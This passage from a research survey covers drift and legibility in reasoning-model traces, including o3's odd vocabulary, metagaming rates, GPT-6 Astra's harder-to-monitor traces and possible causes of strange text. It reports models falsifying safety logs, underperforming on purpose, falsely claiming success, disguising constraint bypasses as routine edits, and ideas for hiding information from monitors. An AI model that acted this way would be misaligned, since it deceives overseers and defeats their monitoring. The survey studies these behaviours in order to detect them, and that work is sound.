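Two samples from an unchanged model still have a distance above zero. To measure this baseline, the researcher randomly splits the reference traces for each prompt in half, computes the distance between the halves, and repeats this for many splits. Each sample of new traces should be the same size as one half.

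For unit vectors, cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance. It follows that the average cosine distance between pairs of traces in a set, $D$, equals the set's total variance. If each sample has $h$ traces, the expected squared distance between the two sample means is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\mu_r-\hat\mu_g\rVert^2=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\frac{D_r+D_g}{h}$$

The last term is sampling noise, which can be larger than the change. *Implicit Actor Critic Coupling via a Supervised Learning Framework for RLVR* (2025) reports an average pairwise distance of only 0.0392 for its method's solutions to AIME problems, higher than GRPO's. The table below assumes a reference model with a spread of 0.04.

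| Compared with the reference | Spread of new traces | True squared distance | Expected result, 8 traces each | Expected result, 128 traces each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference itself (split halves) | 0.04 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0006 |
| A model that has moved | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0150 | 0.0056 |
| A model that has moved and narrowed | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0093 | 0.0034 |

With eight traces per set, the last model appears closer to the reference than the reference is to itself, because the model's narrower output adds less noise. Subtracting $D/h$ for each set corrects this, and the correction matters less with larger samples.

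A classifier needs a similar baseline. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an encoder to identify which model had written a text. It distinguished the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B with 96.8% accuracy. When the texts came from one Llama model under different sampling methods, accuracy was between 50.0% and 59.6%, so sampling explains little of a result like 96.8%. The study used ordinary responses rather than reasoning traces.

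The choice of encoder can matter as much as the choice of distance. Sun and colleagues also tried to identify which of four base models had written a text. Accuracy ranged from 66.0% with BERT, an older encoder, to 87.3% with the newer LLM2vec. A researcher who used only BERT would have underestimated how much the models differed. Repeating the measurement with a second encoder guards against this, although two encoders trained on similar text may miss the same differences.

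### Clusters of reasoning steps

*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to a comparison of reasoning traces with a reference model. It clusters individual reasoning steps from Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, each in four versions: the base model, the base model after RLVR, the base model after SFT on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the base model after SFT followed by RL. Each version generated 256 responses to every problem from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2023 AMC.

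They split the traces into sentences, embedded each sentence with BGE-large, and used k-means to group the vectors from all four versions into 2,000 clusters. K-means repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre, then moves each centre to the average of its vectors. One cluster contained "Hmm, maybe this is getting too convoluted" from one model and "Wow, this is getting messy" from another.

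Matsutani and colleagues then compared how often two versions used each cluster. The frequencies were fairly similar in the base and RL-trained models, but SFT changed them much more. This agrees with the token-level comparison by Meng and colleagues, in which SFT altered the base model's predictions at far more positions than RLVR did.

RL also concentrated the reasoning in fewer kinds of step. Within each model, cluster frequencies fell roughly exponentially from the most common cluster to the rarest. RL made this decline about 2.5 times as steep, and SFT made it about a third as steep. For example, if frequency fell to a tenth of its highest value over 100 places in the base model's ranking, it would do so over 40 places after RL and about 300 after SFT. The direction of both effects stayed the same with 1,000 or 3,000 clusters, with cosine distance, with a second encoder (GTE-base) and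 on programming problems.

The comparison is weaker evidence about language drift. Different developers trained the models on different data. Several base and RL-trained models could handle only 4,096 tokens, while the others could write up to 16,000, and longer traces have room for more kinds of step. Matsutani and colleagues also told the 1.5-billion-parameter models, which might mix Chinese and English, to respond only in English. This instruction would have suppressed one of the most obvious kinds of drift.

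K-means also assigns every sentence to the nearest cluster, even a nonsensical one, so cluster frequencies should come with each sentence's distance from its cluster's centre. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026), a method for detecting false answers, instead starts a new cluster whenever a step's cosine similarity to every existing centre is 0.7 or less. With this method, the clusters to read first in a comparison with a reference model would be those that contain only new traces.

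Some ways of clustering steps don't allow comparison between models. *SARL* (2026) uses a separate encoder to build a map of the reasoning that serves as a training reward, but it clusters each response on its own, so a cluster in one response has no fixed counterpart in another. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) pools steps from many responses into seven clusters, but its vectors come from the model's own hidden states, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. Hidden states from two models aren't directly comparable, which is why Matsutani and colleagues used a shared outside encoder.

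### Following a model through training

No published study seems to have measured embedding distance between the traces of successive RLVR checkpoints and those of a frozen reference model. Matsutani and colleagues compared only finished models. *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (2025) takes measurements at every step of GRPO training, but from the hidden states of the model being trained. Its measure of how many directions a response's hidden states cover rose for Qwen and fell for Llama. Training changes the hidden states as well as the text, so this result doesn't show how much the text changed.

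Tests for changes in a model's outputs come close to measuring how far its reasoning text has moved from a reference model. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) compares altered checkpoints with the initial model, using a family of distances that includes MMD. The test controls the rate of false alarms and needs fewer samples to detect larger changes. However, the paper's experiments look for changes in behaviour such as toxicity, not in the language of reasoning traces.

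Researchers have already produced suitable traces. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates Qwen2.5-1.5B models on the same 500 mathematics problems at 20 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 950. Each checkpoint answers every problem eight times at each of four temperatures, for a total of 320,000 traces per run. The study used a language model to judge the traces. Embedding them and comparing each checkpoint with step 0 would give the missing curve for at least one small model.

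### Rewording, new methods and gibberish

Embeddings are most useful alongside measures of wording. If perplexity or n-gram novelty changes a lot while embedding distance stays near its baseline, the model is probably phrasing familiar steps in new ways. Embeddings can also detect changes that measures of wording miss. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that an embedding-based diversity score fell from 0.32 for a base model to 0.12 for its reasoning version, while a measure of lexical diversity stayed stable or rose, so the outputs became more alike in meaning but not in wording. Most of the loss came during SFT, and the RL stage reversed part of it on most tasks. These scores measure the spread of one model's outputs, not their distance from the base model's outputs.

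A fine-tuned classifier is much more sensitive to phrasing than a distance from a frozen encoder is meant to be. In a test with five chat models, Sun and colleagues' classifier identified the source of 97.1% of responses, and a simpler one that used only counts of words and word pairs reached 85.5%. Yet a classifier trained on another language model's paraphrases of the responses scored 91.4%, so rewording did not remove all the differences between the models. The same test would work on reasoning traces, but the paraphrasing model might repair garbled passages or invent a meaning for them.

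A change in a model's method can raise embedding distance and be mistaken for a change in its language. For example, Nguyen and colleagues' models switched from Python code to ordinary prose, which would almost certainly have raised the distance. Comparing new traces only with reference traces that use the same method removes much of this effect, but someone has to label the methods first, and the comparison is impossible if the reference model never used the method.

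Gibberish can raise the distance without adding new content. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes simulations with several language models in which reinforcement learning rewarded diversity. Across three runs, the embedding distance between them increased, but only because each run repeated its own nonsensical tokens.

Garbled text may also stay close to the reference if it keeps the problem's usual words. After Sun and colleagues shuffled the words of every response, a classifier trained on the shuffled text still identified the source 88.9% of the time, so word order had contributed fairly little. A frozen encoder could be similarly insensitive to word order, although a reader would find shuffled text almost impossible to follow.

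Researchers can test an encoder by deliberately damaging some reference traces and recording how much the distance rises. They might shuffle the words in 1%, 5% and 20% of the chunks, or replace key terms with unrelated ones. *You've Changed* (2025), a paper on detecting when a provider has altered a model, uses a similar check. It replaces a fraction of one model's texts with another's to see how small a change its tests can detect.

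Drift may also differ from one training run to the next. Sullivan and Koller found that small Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR were worse than SFT-trained models at following traces from other runs of the same model, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction. Researchers should therefore measure each run separately, because opposite shifts could cancel in a pooled average and a classifier trained on one run's drift might miss another's.

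## The unusual vocabulary of OpenAI's o3 and later models

The best-known case of strange language in a reasoning model is o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Its traces use a few English words, among them "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow", "vantage" and "marinade", in places where no English speaker would put them. Sometimes these words repeat in long strings. Separately, plainer words such as "watchers" took on new meanings as training went on.

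Outsiders can't score o3's traces against the model it was trained from, because OpenAI hasn't released the weights of either model. Most of the evidence comes from traces published by OpenAI and by two organisations that test its models, Apollo Research and METR.

### What o3 and GPT-5 wrote

In one excerpt, o3 works on an organic chemistry question from GPQA. It writes "cyclohexanone ring overshadow parted" and then makes some sensible remarks about the geometry of the molecule. A few lines later, it writes little except phrases like "But vantage illusions parted". The chemistry is still visible in places, but a reader can't tell what the odd words contribute to it.

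o3's repetitive loops are more extreme. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, gave o3 a string of words it often uses and asked it to work out what they meant. o3 tested whether the words were a code based on word lengths, first letters or synonyms. It then started using the same vocabulary and wrote one 14-word phrase 14 times in a row before it recovered.

Some of the unusual word uses make sense in context. In a test where the developer's instructions conflicted with the user's, o3 wrote "This overshadows user instruction", where most people would have written "overrides". "Marinade" is harder to interpret. It appears 114 times in one collection of o3's published traces, 100 of them in the fixed phrase "they parted disclaim marinade".

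When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, the model wrote similar fragments, including "Ear illusions", "Now overshadow" and "Now sedation", between ordinary notes about saving a trained model. It also put quotation marks where a word should have been. Lucas Sato of METR confirmed that the model was gpt-5-thinking. He also confirmed that METR redacted some longer extracts from the traces, so it isn't possible to tell from the published fragments how common this language was.

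The traces were still useful. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. A reviewer can evidently catch a lot of misbehaviour in traces that contain some gibberish, although this doesn't show how many cases it missed.

### "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "Redwood"

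The evidence for changed meanings comes from Schoen and Nitishinskaya's March 2026 post on metagaming, their term for reasoning about grading, reward or monitoring that is not part of the scenario given to the model. They followed o3 through part of its reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya concentrated on five tests, which they chose partly for technical convenience. They say there is no principled reason to combine them. In one test, the model learns that a high score on a set of questions will block its deployment. In another, it is asked to fix a software problem that can't be fixed, and may falsely claim success. The others involve falsifying safety logs, giving a review board different answers from the ones already submitted in private, and playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

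To find unusual words, the researchers used a method from an earlier paper by Schoen and others, which compares each word's frequency in the traces with its frequency in general web text from 2017 and picks out the extreme outliers. This works well for words like "disclaim" and "illusions", but the researchers found "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" only through extensive manual review. For these three words and "reward", they then measured how often the word referred to something outside the scenario and compared the results across checkpoints.

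Early in this training, o3 rarely used any of the four terms. By the end, it used them more often, and a larger share of those uses referred to oversight or feedback from outside the scenario. For example, a sentence about "watchers" who might check the logs could early on have meant staff at the fictional treatment plant, but later it was more likely to mean whoever was running the test.

Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but o3 seemed to use "Redwood" for almost anything connected with safety or evaluation, including what may have been imaginary datasets of similar tasks. Reading each mention as a claim about the organisation would usually be a mistake. In the five tests, o3 wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". METR also noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being evaluated but attributed the evaluation to Redwood.

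The kind of reasoning that uses these words also became more common. Across the wider set of alignment tests, the share of traces in which the model recognised that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no environments of that kind. Longer traces don't explain the increase, because in the log test metagaming rose steadily while the number of reasoning tokens stayed roughly constant.

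Talk of being evaluated also depended on the prompt. It increased a lot over training in the test where a high score blocked deployment, but not in a version where a low score blocked deployment, which gave the model no reason to fail on purpose. A comparison that uses only mathematics problems, as most in the earlier sections do, could easily miss vocabulary that appears when the model has something to gain from thinking about its overseers.

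Safety training then changed the rates in different directions. The table compares the last capabilities checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released.

| Test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the log test, the rate of misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing this reasoning down. It may also be that safety training changed the model's vocabulary again, and that the language model used to flag metagaming missed reasoning that was still in the trace.

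Knowing what each word means doesn't always make the argument clear. In one test, the model has to answer whether the question is part of a process its developers use to oversee it. In a published trace, o3 reasons that ChatGPT normally denies knowing such things, that the test's designers would therefore expect a denial, and that "no" is the safest answer. A reader can follow each step and still not know whether the model thought it was being overseen. Schoen and Nitishinskaya likewise could not read the reasons for misaligned actions directly from the trace.

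### Measures that detect loops and changed meanings

Loops are easy to detect by counting repeated sequences. If each word in nostalgebraist's example is one token, the 14 copies total 196 tokens, which contain 177 overlapping sequences of 20 tokens. All but the first 14 sequences repeat earlier ones, so the repeated share is 92%. Average surprisal is much less reliable for detecting loops because the later copies are easy to predict.

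Words whose meaning has changed need a different approach, because the sentences around them are still plausible English. Suppose a model writes "watchers" 10 times per million tokens at an early checkpoint, and 2 of those uses refer to outside oversight. At a later checkpoint it writes the word 100 times per million, and 80 of those uses refer to oversight. The word has become 10 times as frequent, but its use for oversight has become 40 times as frequent. If the word had been equally common at both checkpoints and only its meaning had changed, it would not appear in a list of words that became more frequent.

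A word's rank also depends on the comparison text. Against web text, a modest rise in "watchers" is hard to spot among subject words like "developer" and "evaluation". The word would be nearer the top of the list if the comparison were an earlier checkpoint running the same prompts.

| Measure | Repetitive loops of odd words | An ordinary word with a new meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under the reference | Spikes at the first copy, then may fall below normal | Hardly changes |
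| Token-level KL | High where the loop starts, often low inside it | May be high where the model chooses the word, without showing why |
| Word frequency against web text | Detects rare words | Usually misses it |
| Word frequency against an earlier checkpoint | Detects them | Detects it only if the word also becomes more common |
| Share of repeated 20-token sequences | Detects them | Misses it |
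| Embedding distance | Hard to predict for gibberish | Small for whole traces, perhaps larger for just the sentences with the word |
| Labelling what each use refers to | Unnecessary | Detects it |

Since labelling every word in every trace would be impossible, one could list the words that have become more common since an earlier checkpoint, sample a few dozen uses of each from both checkpoints, and have a person or another language model label what each use means. This would probably have found "watchers", but it would miss a word whose meaning changed while its frequency stayed constant, unless someone thought to include it.

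### Whether safety training produced the loops

Strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions" are far rarer in traces from the o3 checkpoint before safety training than in those from the released model, although "Myself" and "Redwood" are already common in the earlier traces and words such as "watchers" have already shifted. After seeing the earlier traces, Schoen no longer thought that reinforcement learning on capabilities had caused all of o3's strange language.

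OpenAI's safety training for o3 included deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Part of this method is supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces. Schoen concludes that this stage was largely responsible for the loops. The finding surprised Schoen, who had understood from OpenAI's papers and statements that safety training had little effect on how readable the traces were.

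The short excerpts that Schoen and Nitishinskaya published from the earlier checkpoint fit this account. In one, about whether a monitor would notice that o3 had used code against instructions, o3 writes that they can "inspect vantage of conversation". The grammar is broken and "vantage" is out of place, but the meaning is clear enough and no words or phrases are repeated. However, the evidence is a before-and-after comparison of one model. No public experiment has repeated the safety training with and without SFT on traces, and Schoen accepts that such training need not damage legibility in general.

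If Schoen is right, the choice of reference model matters a great deal for o3. Comparing the released o3 with the pretrained model would show the loops and the changed meanings together, and someone might attribute both to reinforcement learning. Measuring the change during capabilities training, and then the change from the end of that training to the released model, would separate them.

Some words that o3 repeats in loops also carry meaning elsewhere. "Illusions" appears in the worst repetitive strings, but in the trace about developer oversight o3 uses it for false suggestions that someone is watching, which is close to its English meaning. The meaning of "Myself" is disputed. Schoen thinks o3 often uses it for the part of the model that writes the trace, and "ChatGPT" for the part that writes the answer. nostalgebraist considered the same idea but became less sure of it because "I" or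 "we" could replace "Myself" in many sentences.

### Is o3 an outlier?

nostalgebraist agrees that the long loops probably do nothing useful and did not come from capabilities training. The disagreement is about what happens to other models. Schoen holds that meanings drift by default when training rewards only outcomes, unless a developer does something to prevent it. nostalgebraist and 1a3orn, another pseudonymous writer, think legibility depends on messy details of the training setup and of the model it starts from, and that o3 is the odd one out.

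The best evidence from nostalgebraist and 1a3orn is that many other models don't write like o3. nostalgebraist lists Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and several others, whose traces are all much closer to ordinary English. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and some probably had more reinforcement learning. If o3's language were the normal result of rewarding answers and ignoring the wording, at least one other developer's model should have ended up with it too. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in nearly that way, and nostalgebraist recalls its traces as much more readable than o3's. 1a3orn read hundreds of traces from models such as Ling, MiniMax and DeepSeek and found nothing comparable.

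1a3orn also objects to counting OpenAI's models separately. The GPT-5 models are closely related to o3, so their odd vocabulary may be inherited and adds little to the case that other developers should expect the same. Schoen regrets that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b doesn't use the vocabulary at all, because researchers outside OpenAI could otherwise have studied it there.

Schoen also cites evidence from other models. R1-Zero's reasoning traces were hard to read and mixed languages, which DeepSeek took steps to fix in R1. Meta reported something similar for its programming model, Code World Model. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and declined early in reinforcement learning, but it could increase later if a few attempts containing it succeeded and training reinforced them. Schoen also points out that o3's unusual terms were more frequent on GPQA than in the alignment tests,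 so they aren't a reaction to strange test scenarios. Other tests have found illegible traces in DeepSeek and Qwen models, though nostalgebraist found far fewer when repeating the R1 experiment with a different hosting company.

Much of the argument depends on training that outsiders cannot see. A developer can make traces more readable by rewarding readable ones, by fine-tuning on them, or by accident, if a grader sees the trace along with the answer. Few developers say which of these they do. Anthropic's Claude models write fluent traces, and nostalgebraist cited Anthropic's statement that it had not applied reinforcement learning directly to the traces since Claude 4.5. But those models had first learned from the traces of earlier Claude models, and it later emerged that the grader had seen the trace in some episodes for several recent models. Schoen concludes that no Claude model can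 show what happens without training pressure on the trace.

nostalgebraist's reply is a serious one. If an illegible trace supports the default view, and a legible one only suggests hidden pressure, then no observation of a finished model could count against it. The one intervention that people outside OpenAI know much about, SFT on o3's traces, apparently made them worse, so it isn't safe to assume that unseen interventions elsewhere made traces better. Schoen answers that SFT and a reward applied to the trace are different kinds of pressure, and that their effects needn't be the same.

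There is good evidence for drift within o3, because it compares checkpoints of the same run, and for the loops being unusual, because anyone who reads a few traces will notice them. Neither is much evidence of how common subtle changes in what words mean are. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find "watchers" in a model they were studying closely, so a person could read hundreds of traces from Qwen or Kimi, find them normal, and miss the same thing. 1a3orn would not be surprised to find it there, and regards a special word for the grader as ordinary jargon. Schoen claims only that changes of this size already make misaligned reasoning harder to spot, not that models invent a new language.

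Researchers could settle more of this with an open training run than by reading more output from finished models. They would need to start from a model whose developers had documented any reasoning traces in its training data, apply long reinforcement learning without rewarding or penalizing the content of the trace, and save checkpoints for others to label. Ettinger and colleagues have released checkpoints from an open pipeline, but their models train on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning begins.

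### Non-Latin script in GPT-5.3-Codex

Schoen and nostalgebraist both say that newer OpenAI models mostly read more like ordinary English, but one of them used non-Latin scripts more often. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and found that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2 called Robin Alpha. OpenAI included these findings in the system card, or safety report, that it published with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

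At those rates, a 10,000-token trace would contain an average of 55 such tokens for GPT-5.3-Codex and one or two for each of the other models. Greek letters from formulas could hardly explain a more than thirtyfold difference. Apollo reports that the foreign words often fit the meaning of the surrounding English sentence. They were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops.

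Foreign words can cause a large token-level divergence without much loss of content. If the reference model gave each foreign token a surprisal of 12 nats, these tokens would add 0.066 nats to the mean surprisal per token and would dominate any list of the most surprising tokens. But a reader or monitor that knows Chinese loses nothing when a Chinese word replaces its English equivalent, and an encoder trained on many languages should place the two versions of the sentence close together. This doesn't apply to foreign words inside loops, so a script count is more informative alongside the share of repeated text.

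GPT-5.3-Codex did little to settle the dispute about o3. Schoen sees it as a problem for anyone who explains each oddity by a separate fault in training, since none of those explanations predicted the new oddity in this model. But nostalgebraist would expect a new oddity at OpenAI and none in the new Claude models if the oddities are specific to OpenAI.

### Readable but less informative traces in GPT-6 Astra

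With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's concern has shifted from odd words in the reasoning traces to information the traces leave out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its traces than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write down incriminating information. The company has seen no evidence of steganography, which here means hiding necessary reasoning inside text that seems to be about something else. OpenAI says that keeping traces monitorable remains a core goal of its research, but that it also needs ways to check a model's alignment without them.

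OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol acted as the monitor and tried to work out from a trace what a model had done, for example whether a hint had influenced its answer. Astra's traces were harder to monitor than Sol's at most trace lengths, mainly because they were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. In several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length.

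Some of the remaining gap came from wording. On coding tasks with an impossible requirement, Sol's reasoning tended to be explicit about bypassing the constraint, while Astra's often described the same workaround as normal restructuring of the code. OpenAI calls Astra's wording "somewhat more ambiguous and less legible", though it attributes most of the difference in that test to the monitor's threshold. In two other tests, Astra's reasoning justified its answer on grounds that looked independent of the influence the monitor was supposed to find. The problem with such traces is faithfulness, which a frequency count or a perplexity score would not detect because every word is normal English.

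Astra can also change how it writes on request to a degree that earlier models could not. OpenAI asked models to follow rules about their traces, such as avoiding certain words. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When asked to alternate capital and small letters, Astra solved a physics problem in a trace that a person can read with a little effort, but to which any reference model would assign extremely low probability. When told not to think about a history question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. A reference model would probably assign that passage fairly high probability, even though it contains nothing about how Astra got the answer.

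OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant pressure came from grading Astra's traces directly. This gives some support to nostalgebraist and 1a3orn, since the published examples are in plain English with none of o3's vocabulary. But the examples are only a few short excerpts, and OpenAI's statement doesn't address how far Astra learned its style by imitating readable traces before reinforcement learning began.

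## Explanations of the strange text: shorthand, filler or drift

The dispute over o3 is partly about what its odd words do. An overseer can skip them if they are filler, but if the model reasons with them, an overseer who can't read them misses part of the reasoning. Perplexity and KL divergence can be equally high either way, so telling the two cases apart requires some account of how the text arose.

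### Six possible causes

In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, 1a3orn (2025) lists six causes of the strange text and expects several to act together. Each cause leads to a different prediction.

| Cause | How the odd text would arise | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient language | New words and meanings help the model solve problems in less space | Deleting the odd text hurts performance a great deal |
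| By-product of credit assignment | Useless text happens to accompany successful reasoning | Deleting it hurts a little or not at all |
| Context refresh | Filler separates the model from a failed line of thought, so it tries something new | Deleting it hurts somewhat, or at least lowers pass@k; it comes in large blocks |
| Deliberate obfuscation | The model hides its reasoning from overseers | It is more common where someone is likely to check the trace |
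| Natural drift | The wording wanders because nothing holds it in place | Penalising odd language costs no performance |
| Conflicting learned habits | Two habits that work well separately interfere with each other | It appears on unusual questions and doesn't grow much during training |

1a3orn predicts the effect of deletion only for the efficient language, by-product and context refresh explanations. Under natural drift, if the altered words still carry the reasoning, deleting them should hurt it, but translating them into ordinary English should not. Translating a more efficient language should also preserve the reasoning, but make the trace longer. Deletion can't identify obfuscation, because the odd text might hide necessary steps or be a decoy.

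1a3orn also expects a working language invented by a model to follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, the pattern in human languages where a word's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank. By-products and context refreshes would not have to follow it. This would be easy to check, but a good fit would be weak evidence of such a language, since a model trained on human text might keep human word frequencies whatever it uses the words for.

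The evidence for context refresh is mostly suggestive. In one published trace, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes that it is going insane and that it will step back, and then answers the question coherently. The repetition may have helped o3 change course, or it may have ended without helping. If context refresh is the main cause of the strange text, models with tools should produce less of it, because a tool call also interrupts a repetitive line of thought.

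1a3orn doubts that the strange text is deliberate obfuscation, since a model has little reason to learn to obfuscate unless training rewards or penalizes the content of its trace. o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as ordinary human text does on science questions, and 6,943 times as often in alignment tests, where it had more reason to hide something. This counts against obfuscation for "marinade" but not for every word, and a model could also hide information in normal English. MattN, a commenter on the typology, notes that a choice among eight adjectives for a plan, such as "firm", "robust" or "sound", can carry three bits of information. 1a3orn replies that these words already differ in meaning, so a model has little reason to build a second code from them. Perplexity would be a poor test for such a code, because each adjective is fairly probable.

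The strange text may be natural drift, like the language of people on an isolated island, which changes over centuries without becoming better suited to the island. Sullivan and Koller suggest that the drift in current frontier models arose during RLVR on unfamiliar reasoning tasks, although evidence from the earlier o3 checkpoint indicates that o3's repetitive loops came largely from safety training. 1a3orn thinks drift can't be the whole explanation, because penalising unusual language seems to reduce performance somewhat. DeepSeek, for example, reported slightly worse results when it rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. But that reward targeted language mixing, and it could have removed useful human shorthand as easily as an invented language.

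The explanation can also change during training. In one scenario from the typology, odd words begin as accidents, then happen to help the model break out of repetitive reasoning, and finally become useful in the reasoning itself. Deleting them would do little harm at an early checkpoint but a lot at a later one.

### How reward reinforces useless text

1a3orn illustrates the by-product explanation with an athlete who wins several games in red socks and then wears them to every important match. In RLVR, a model might reason well, repeat a word needlessly and then give the correct answer. GRPO applies the advantage to the whole output, so the update makes both the reasoning and the repetition more likely in similar contexts.

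However, one rewarded repetition doesn't mean training favours repetition on average. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets four right, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. At one point in its reasoning, the model has a 10% chance of repeating a word, and the repetition doesn't affect the answer. In a basic policy-gradient update, an attempt with the repetition changes the repetition's log-odds by 0.9 times the attempt's advantage, and an attempt without it changes them by −0.1 times the attempt's advantage. The table leaves out the learning rate and assumes that one of the eight attempts contains the repetition.

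| Where the repetition falls | From that attempt | From the other correct attempts | From the other wrong attempts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a correct attempt | +0.9 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| In a wrong attempt | −0.9 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −1.0 |

The repetition is equally likely to appear in successful and failed attempts, so the average change in its probability is zero. This remains true if the model repeats words only after good reasoning, because successful attempts without the repetition then make it less likely. A completely useless habit can therefore spread only by luck. This can happen because each update uses only a few attempts, and nothing reverses a lucky rise if the habit is harmless and training includes no penalty for length or divergence. Among thousands of possible habits, a few could become common this way.

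Some features of training can systematically favor text that would otherwise be reinforced only by chance. For example, the original GRPO loss divides each attempt's loss by its length, so adding filler to a wrong attempt weakens the penalty on each token. Unless training rewards brevity, a model may also keep writing down intermediate results that it once needed but can now do without.

One remedy is to give different parts of a trace different amounts of credit. *Video-FLAIR* (2026), which trains models to reason about video, does this because equal credit spreads the training signal over hedges, filler and repeated openings. It splits the trace into sentence-like pieces and gives extra credit to those that refer to a marked object or time in the video. It also adds a little credit for any piece with at least four ordinary words and subtracts some for hedges such as "maybe". This last rule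 would probably still reward o3's strings of odd words, which are long enough and contain no hedges.

### Gibberish in Meta's Code World Model

The late growth of gibberish in Meta's Code World Model also fits the by-product explanation. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on the model, reports that this happened especially in software engineering tasks, where the model could take up to 128 turns and use 131,000 tokens before receiving a single reward at the end. A successful attempt of that length can contain a lot of useless text and still earn the reward. Meta also used no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept the wording close to an earlier model's.

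Meta discarded any attempt containing a token that was both rare and improbable. A token counted as rare if its number in the vocabulary was above 100,000 out of 128,256, because the tokenizer gives rarer tokens higher numbers. It counted as improbable if the model gave it a log-probability below −13.8, or less than about one chance in 950,000. According to *CWM*, this stopped any growth in gibberish and worked better than detectors based only on probability and position.

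The filter uses the probability from the model that wrote the token, so it catches accidental tokens, which are improbable under that model, but not habits the model has already learned. If a model had come to write "lantern" for "check" 10% of the time, the word would pass the filter despite a very high surprisal under the frozen reference. The filter therefore works by removing accidents before training can reinforce them. Its success fits the by-product explanation, though *CWM* doesn't test whether the gibberish had acquired a use by the time it was growing.

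Habits can also pass from one training run to the next. In each of three main rounds, Meta ran reinforcement learning on software tasks, selected successful traces, and used them for SFT on the original model before starting reinforcement learning again. The selection removed some bad habits that reinforcement learning had left, such as editing mistakes. A strange phrase that passed the selection would be part of the next run's starting style.

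### Filler in small-scale experiments

Small models can learn to write nonsense alongside good reasoning. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the autumn 2025 cohort of the SPAR research programme, further trained Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In some runs on school arithmetic, the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.5 and added a small reward for entropy. The smaller model wrote more and more odd tokens while its accuracy held steady or rose.

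In one example, a girl earns $80 a week and wants an $800 phone, and her old phone has a trade-in value of $240. The trace subtracts 240 from 800 and divides 560 by 80 in clear English, with fragments of code and text in several writing systems between the steps. The reference model would assign this text an extremely low probability, but a reader can skip the fragments and follow the solution. Some odd tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in several runs with different random seeds. Chance alone wouldn't produce the same words repeatedly, so something in the starting model or the setup probably made them more likely.

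A temperature of 1.5 is not realistic, and these runs damaged the wording of the final answers as well as the traces. The project also produced nonsense more directly, by rewarding KL divergence from the starting model. Models trained this way often solved the problem legibly and then added long strings of meaningless tokens.

Training a model to write more than it needs may have a similar effect. williawa, a commenter on the project, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast events and found that its traces kept getting shorter. williawa then penalised traces whose length fell outside a target range. A range centred on 600 tokens gave normal text, 1,000 gave strange text and 1,600 gave complete nonsense. This fits the idea that the model filled the required space with whatever did least harm, but the evidence is anecdotal until someone repeats the result, and williawa had deleted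 the logs.

The SPAR project also tried small token budgets, hoping they would produce compressed reasoning that worked but was hard to read, but they did not. With a mixture of 10-token and 500-token budgets, the 7-billion-parameter model used about 270 tokens on the 10-token problems and solved 86.5% of them, compared with 88.8% of the 500-token problems. In a longer run with a 50-token budget, the model learned to hit the target exactly but mostly stopped doing useful work. In one trace, it gave a wrong answer of 14 metres and then repeated it to fill the space. Gradually lowering the budget shortened traces to about 180 tokens. These were generally legible, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. Larger models might do better. The reward also made long runs difficult because it penalised small deviations from the budget.

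### Compression measured in bits

If a model does learn a useful shorthand, perplexity will probably rise even when the content stays the same. Full sentences contain many predictable words, and removing them leaves the less predictable ones. Total surprisal is a fairer comparison. An ideal code can store a token that has probability $q$ in $-\log_2 q$ bits, so a trace with $T$ tokens has a code length of

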